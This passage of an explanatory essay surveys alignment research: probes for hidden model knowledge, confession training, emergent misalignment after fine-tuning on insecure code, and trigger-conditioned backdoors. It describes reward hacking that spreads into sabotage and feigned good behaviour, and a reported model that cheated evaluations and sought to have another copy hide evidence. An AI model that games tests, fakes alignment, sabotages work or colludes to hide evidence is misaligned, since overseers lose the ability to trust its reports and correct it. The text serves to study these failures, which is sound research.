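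One group of proposals tries to make translation simpler by starting with a very simple predictor. Designers would train an honest reporter for it, then enlarge the predictor in small steps and update the reporter each time. Each update might take fewer bits than switching to predicting the evaluator. ARC says this resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so requires only small changes.

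ARC replies that a predictor may acquire a fundamentally different way of predicting, with no intermediate steps. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, a predictor might first simulate individual cells and later track moving patterns called gliders. The honest reporter then needs a second translation, even if the new method at first contributes little to the predictions. Predicting the evaluator for that part may take fewer bits than that translation. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the model's knowledge.

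### Weak supervisors and strong students

Experiments can test what models do on questions with known answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak language model in place of a fallible human evaluator. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, errors included. A strong model that learned to imitate the weak model would make the same mistakes, while one that used its own knowledge would do better.

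They measured the result with the fraction

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of a strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap. Perfect imitation of the supervisor recovers none of it.

The tests covered 22 language data sets, chess puzzles and ChatGPT reward modeling, in which a model learns to judge answers. With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap on the language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Recovery was particularly poor on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. No method worked consistently across settings. In preliminary trials, Burns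 and colleagues also found no strong results from approaches such as training only some of a network's layers, which weakens the hope that last-layer retraining is an easy fix.

These results are evidence against the view that training on flawed labels must produce a model that copies the flaws. But the experiment removes one of the main advantages of the evaluator-predicting reporter. GPT-4 may have no ready-made representation of how a small model errs, whereas future systems will probably have detailed representations of human behavior. Burns and colleagues say that imitation may be easier to avoid in their experiment for this reason. They add that the strong models' pretraining data included a great deal of human-level work, which may have made the models' knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

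*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the point about label errors. It derives bounds on the strong model's error and concludes that training should not go on too long, because the strong model can overfit to the weak supervisor's labels. It also proves that, for some regression problems and under certain assumptions, the strong model can outperform its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The outcome therefore depends on the training process as well as the quality of the labels.

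### Reading the answer from inside the model

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether the truth can still be read from inside a model that gives false answers. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight language models with 12 data sets.

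They then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's questions only. The correct answer and the model's output agree on these questions, so a probe could learn to track either one. This resembles the choice between ARC's two reporters. Testing a probe on Bob's questions shows which one it tracks, because the model's output there is often false.

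The probes mostly tracked the truth, especially in the middle layers. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method recovered 75 percent of a gap between 0.53 and 0.87, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 92 percent on two of the data sets but only 40 percent on a third, which consisted of science questions.

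A second technique searched the activations for unusual patterns instead of the right answer. Using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behavior, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector could flag an untrustworthy answer even if it couldn't supply the correct one.

The quirky models are encouraging evidence that an honest reporter can be simple, since a linear probe is about as short as a translation could be. But they may be an easy case, because the researchers added Bob's errors by lightly retraining models that had already learned a great deal from human text, and the questions had answers that people understand. ARC's hardest cases involve knowledge that the model never represents in human terms.

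Later studies used other kinds of concealment. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They uncovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computations, though the secret was only a single familiar word.

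*Did you lie?* (2026) tested probes on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2. After a model gave an answer, the researchers asked it whether it had lied and read its activations when it replied yes or no. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful lowered the median to 0.79. A probe this accurate gives useful evidence about a model's honesty but still makes many mistakes.

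### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehavior. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI presented a method that has a model write a separate confession after its main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the reward for an honest confession as independent of the task reward, so a model that cheated loses no task reward by admitting it. The same paper reports that the method rarely missed misbehavior.

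This method relies on honesty being easier for the model than deception. A model has to work out what the grader can check to invent a convincing cover story, but it only has to report what it did to confess. Honesty may well be easier when the grader can verify the misbehavior. When the grader can't, a model could earn the same reward by confessing only to what the grader would suspect. This policy is the evaluator-predicting reporter applied to the model's own conduct.

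*Split Personality Training* also describes a test of whether such honesty generalizes. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden, misaligned objectives in adversarial tests. The hopeful case predicts this kind of generalization, since admitting to a goal is very different from admitting to a factual mistake. However, researchers had planted those objectives, so they could tell whether the admissions were true. *Split Personality Training* itself puts the honest persona in add-on weights that are switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the main model behaves.

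Two other studies from 2026 give reason for more caution about honesty training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compared it with an observer trained to detect problems in a model. The best honesty-trained version of Qwen3.6-27B scored slightly below the observer, with a mean AUROC of 0.864, or 0.884 when prompts asked for honesty. It may have been at a disadvantage because its training examples came from a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

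*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested honesty training on two Qwen3 models that avoid or distort some topics. As a control, the researchers trained the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers not designed to teach honesty. This also led to high honesty scores. When they used Alpaca answers rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.2 instead, the scores were about the same as without training. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have taught the models non-Chinese values. If so, a model may seem more honest because it imitates different opinions rather than because it reports more of what it knows.

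*K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on real scientific requests, suggests that honesty depends on something besides general ability. If honest reporting came easily to any capable model, better models should overclaim less, but the benchmark found no such pattern. The share of assessments tagged for overclaiming ranged from 6.4 to 68.2 percent across models. Claude Opus 5 was tagged in 32.6 percent of its assessments, while a GPT-5.6 model that scored only 0.16 points lower overall was tagged in 9.7 percent. The benchmark can't identify which training choices caused the difference.

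The course of training can also matter. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on logic problems whose answers a program can verify. Some problems have a conclusion that follows from the given facts and others don't, so a model can bluff by claiming a conclusion that doesn't follow. In five runs with rewards above a predicted threshold for honesty, honesty in the training samples still fell until steps 29 to 34 before recovering. In some runs with higher rewards for honesty, it dipped to between 92 and 96 percent around step 31, although every scheduled evaluation of those runs found the model 97 to 100 percent honest. Bluffing was temporarily easier to learn even where the rewards eventually favored honesty, and it could be corrected because the program could detect when a conclusion didn't follow.

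## What language models learn when several solutions fit

In the bluffing experiments, a program could check every conclusion. Developers of language models usually can't check as thoroughly, and their data often fit a narrow rule and a broad one equally well. The clearest examples come from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller, specialized data set. If every answer in that set gives bad medical advice, the model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, since both rules fit the data perfectly.

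### Models trained on insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. None of the requests mentioned security. As the researchers had expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests of this kind.

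They then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o judge rated each answer from 0 to 100, and they discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

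Betley and colleagues used three control datasets to help explain what the model learned, training six models on each and ten on the main data. One control set contained secure code, and another contained examples of complying with harmful requests. The third contained the same insecure code as the main data, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The models trained on the control sets did not show the same broad misalignment. Since the third set contained the same code, the code alone can't be responsible. The researchers suspect that the model responds to the intent that the answers imply. An assistant that slips flaws into someone's program seems malicious unless that person asked for them.

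They got a similar result with data that contain no advice or code. They instructed a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and then deleted the instruction from the data. This left lists of numbers in which 666 and 911 came up often. GPT-4o fine-tuned on these lists also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for a reply in Python. These models had therefore learned something between the narrow rule and the fully general one.

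### How reliable the effect is

The 20 percent figure comes from questions that the researchers selected. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on a separate set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. Language models therefore do not all prefer the broad solution.

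Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the coding task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The versions trained on secure and insecure code began to show different levels of misalignment after about 40 steps, while they were still improving at the task.

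*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) may help to explain the disagreement. The researchers compared how often fine-tuned models showed a behavior inside the training domain and outside it. They converted both rates to positions on a bell curve and found that the results lay close to a single straight line for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so when the behavior spread less, it was mainly because the model had learned less of it. But when the researchers fine-tuned only the later layers on unsafe behavior, the line became less steep, and the model learned the behavior well inside the training domain while showing it less outside. The balance between the two solutions therefore depends partly on which weights training can change.

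### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

The narrow solution might simply be out of reach for these models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. While fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about one topic, they added a penalty for changing its behavior on other topics:

loss = misfit to the harmful advice + λ × (difference from the original model on other topics),

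where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. With this penalty, the model learned to give harmful advice on the chosen topic and behaved normally elsewhere. The narrow solution therefore exists and a model can learn it, but ordinary fine-tuning finds the broad one.

The researchers could now compare the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. They measured efficiency by how well a solution fit the training data for a given size of change to the model, and stability by how much the fit deteriorated when they added small random disturbances to that change. The broad solution was more efficient and more stable. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the model already used something like it.

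Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find the narrow solution without adding a penalty by raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. No run produced a model that fit the training data equally well and behaved meaningfully better on other questions.

Efficiency in this sense is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring a simplicity preference in a language model with two competing solutions. Training favors small changes because it starts from the existing weights and moves in small steps, and explicit penalties on the size of the change strengthen this tendency. If the penalty grows with the square of the size, a narrow solution that needs a change twice as large incurs four times the penalty. The result also agrees with a rough comparison of description lengths,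 since "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

The measure isn't circular either, because the penalty gave the researchers an example of each solution, and the narrow one could have turned out to be more efficient. But they already knew which solution training prefers when they looked for properties that could explain it. Using efficiency to predict the outcome in new cases would be a harder test.

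The preference also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A small change can make a model broadly malicious only if the model already represents malice, presumably learned from text about villains, scams and bad advice. The experiments don't show that malice is simple for a network with random weights.

### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for that prior representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports. The differences lay along largely the same few directions in all four, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from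 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model without the fine-tune produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that the broad solution reuses a structure the model already has. But removing the structure also eliminated the narrow bad behavior, so developers can't use this method to teach the narrow behavior without the broad misalignment.

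When Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four domains instead of one, broad misalignment increased. A preference for simplicity, measured by description length, would predict this, because a narrow rule needs a separate clause for each domain, while "give bad advice" stays the same length however many domains there are.

The other result fits less well with one common account of simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues attribute the preference for simple functions to the large number of parameter settings that produce them. If this explained emergent misalignment, one might expect the weights to move freely in some directions without affecting the loss. Nadaf found no such directions. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the relevant directions as along random ones, so even small movements affected it strongly. The broad solution may be easy to learn because it is close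 to the starting weights, rather than because it occupies a large share of the parameter space. However, Nadaf's measurement describes the model before the harmful fine-tune, so it does not show how much space surrounds the solution that training eventually finds.

These results come from one model and one author, and Nadaf's own fine-tunes did not reproduce the most important control. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose. The intended difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement of the first training step.

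Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three families of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a bad persona that the model already has, the data imply a bad intent or context, or the training process itself favors the broad solution. All three could be partly right. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, for instance, Zhao and Wu (2026) propose that a model has local personas and a default persona that influences its behavior in every context, and that only changes to the default spread widely. Across 120 fine-tuned models, how narrowly a behavior generalized was related to how closely the training context's persona resembled the default, with a correlation of 0.72 for one Qwen model.

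*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fine-tuned models on answers that people had posted online to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, though to a lesser degree. None of the persona accounts easily explains the effect of the upvoted answers, since a popular and correct answer about chemistry hardly implies a malicious author. Perhaps any further training on unusual data undoes some of a model's earlier safety training. If so, emergent misalignment comes partly from losing an old solution rather than from learning a simple new one.

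### Training that rewards cheating

Betley and colleagues put the bad answers in their training data. In ordinary development, a model may instead discover bad behavior during reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs without showing the model what to write. A model that passes a coding test without solving the problem, for example by altering the test, is reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else such a model learns.

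Researchers first gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, either in synthetic documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. Training rewarded cheating on these tasks, and the model learned to cheat. Although training had not rewarded it for doing so, the model also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, feign good behavior, and sabotage code when the researchers used it as a programming assistant.

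The model learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, so explaining that step requires no preference for simplicity. The spread from cheating to sabotage needs a separate explanation, and it resembles emergent misalignment. A pretrained model can apparently learn "be the kind of assistant that cheats and does harm" more easily than "cheat on these tests and otherwise behave well".

The same study shows a limit to this. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it standard safety training on chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in tasks where it had to act. The two stages of training had taught it good behavior in one setting and bad behavior in another. Safety training on more varied prompts worked better. Models therefore seem to generalize broadly when the data fit more than one rule, but they can learn a more conditional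 rule when the data support one.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A reader of their post pointed out that misalignment was low in all but one of their tests and that the error bars were fairly wide. Reward hacking may therefore lead to much less misalignment in some setups than in Anthropic's.

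### Changing the instruction

Inoculation prompting lets developers change what a model generalizes from bad examples without removing them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with math problems whose answers are all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. To keep only the capitals, developers add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and leave the answers unchanged. When they later test the model without the instruction, it replies in English and still often uses capitals. If the training instruction is about capitals instead, the model replies in Spanish with almost no capitals.

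The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that normally cause it: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the models still learned the narrow behavior but gave misaligned answers to other questions much less often.

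The content of the instruction matters. For insecure code, describing the specific flaw worked as well as the general sentence about malice. A placebo describing a model that writes code, with no mention of errors, did not work, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training does less to change the model as a whole. As in gradient starvation, an output that already has a high probability has little influence on training. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1 to 95 percent, that influence becomes about twenty times smaller. The capitals are as surprising as before, so their influence does not shrink.

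A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, supports this explanation. Before training, the researchers measured how strongly an instruction brought out a trait such as playfulness or brevity. This predicted how much the instruction suppressed the trait when they included it in training. In one case, the instruction elicited more of the trait than the training data contained, and training then reduced the trait.

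Tan and colleagues also tested inoculation prompts that relied on associations they had trained into the model. They first trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to use capitals when told "You are Alice", then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. The sentence about Bob suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but the sentence about Alice was less effective at suppressing capitals. An instruction can therefore work through something the model has only recently learned, which is further evidence that the easiest solution for a model to learn depends on its earlier training.

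Inoculation is hard to reconcile with the idea that training selects the shortest rule that produces the answers. The added instruction doesn't alter the answers or the length of a rule like "be malicious", but it affects how much the model has to change to produce those answers. A model that already follows instructions needs almost no change when the instruction is present, so "be malicious when told to" becomes the easy solution to learn.

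MacDiarmid and colleagues got a similar result in reinforcement learning. When they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the hacking no longer led to broader misalignment. Experiments at the AI Security Institute seem to conflict with this. A prompt inviting the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment there, although the differences may be noise.

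Inoculated models still give misaligned answers in rare cases, and Tan and colleagues brought out more of them with a system prompt that merely mentioned the kind of code the model writes. Developers also have to know what to put in the instruction. They can inoculate against insecure code because they can see that the code is insecure. If graders believe a sycophantic model's false answers, nobody will know that those examples need an instruction.

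### Longer answers and exploited tests

Ordinary shortcuts are also common in reward models, which developers use to provide rewards. These models learn from human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of answers written to differ mainly in one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models favored the answer with more of the feature in over 60 percent of pairs, and their preferences conflicted with human ones in about 40 percent. Further training on examples that broke the link between these features and quality reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

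The bias toward longer answers fits the view that networks prefer readily available features, because a model can detect length far more easily than accuracy. But length may also have been a useful clue in the training data, since fuller answers are often better. To find out how much of the bias arises because length is easy to detect, researchers would have to compare length with an equally reliable clue that is harder to detect, as Hermann and colleagues did with circles and squares.

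A language model trained against such a reward model can earn reward by writing longer answers, which makes length a proxy goal. More capable models find more elaborate proxies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

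The cheating was extensive enough to make the measurement unusable. METR estimates how long a task would take a human if a model can complete it half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

This is clear evidence that a frontier model sometimes pursues a passing score instead of the intended result, but not that simplicity caused it. The model may cheat because training rewarded similar exploits. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts may affect how often the model cheats, and its tests measured capability rather than alignment. Slipping code into a submission to learn about hidden tests is also not obviously a simple strategy, and nobody has compared its complexity with solving the task.

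METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed far less misbehavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The reported incidents already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

### Good behavior can spread too

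If a model learns broad badness from narrow bad data because the broad solution is simpler, it should also learn broad goodness from narrow good data. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* with Mistral 7B, a fairly small open model. They first trained it to be helpful without any safety training. After that, more than 90 percent of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were good responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal activity.

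The models became much safer on a general benchmark, which also covers weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. Even in the worst case, the share of harmful responses fell by about 56 percentage points. The models also improved on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. For example, when the researchers removed every example that also concerned weapons from the harassment set, the resulting models still did better on weapons.

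It is unclear from these numbers how much goodness the models learned. A model that refuses every request on the benchmark gets a perfect score, so part of the improvement could come from a shortcut such as "refuse anything that sounds bad". The worst of the narrow models still gave harmful responses about a third of the time or more, and training on many kinds of harmful request worked better than training on one.

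Another part of the experiment suggests that the models learned more than how to refuse. The researchers had used four sets of principles to produce the good responses, three of them based on well-known ethical theories. They then asked each model whether it agreed with statements typical of each theory. Models trained on consequentialist responses, which judge actions by their results, became more likely to endorse consequentialist statements and less likely to endorse ones about absolute duties. Models trained on duty-based responses shifted the other way. Both shifts occurred even when the training examples concerned only harassment or illegal activity. The fourth set, based on deferring to humans, had a weaker effect.

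Work on emergent misalignment also provides some support. According to Betley and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. They also found that a small amount of further training on good examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when those examples came from a different domain. Since a minority of good examples was enough to stop bad behavior from spreading, the results suggest that bad behavior is not always the simpler solution.

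Together, these experiments suggest that models prefer broad solutions, and that the data determines whether the broad solution is good or bad. This somewhat supports the hopeful argument that training is unlikely to produce schemers. A schemer follows a rule with an exception, as does a model that gives bad advice only about medicine, and fine-tuning tends not to produce such rules unless something in the data requires them.

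Models learn exceptions when the data contain them. Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a certain word appeared in the user's message. Tan and colleagues built a data set for this purpose, with 6,000 insecure examples that included a trigger and 6,000 secure ones that didn't. Real training data may contain a similar division by accident if graders catch bad behavior in some situations and reward it in others. The model could then learn to tell these situations apart.

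A preference for broad rules also does little to favor an honest model over a sycophantic one, since both follow rules that apply to every question.
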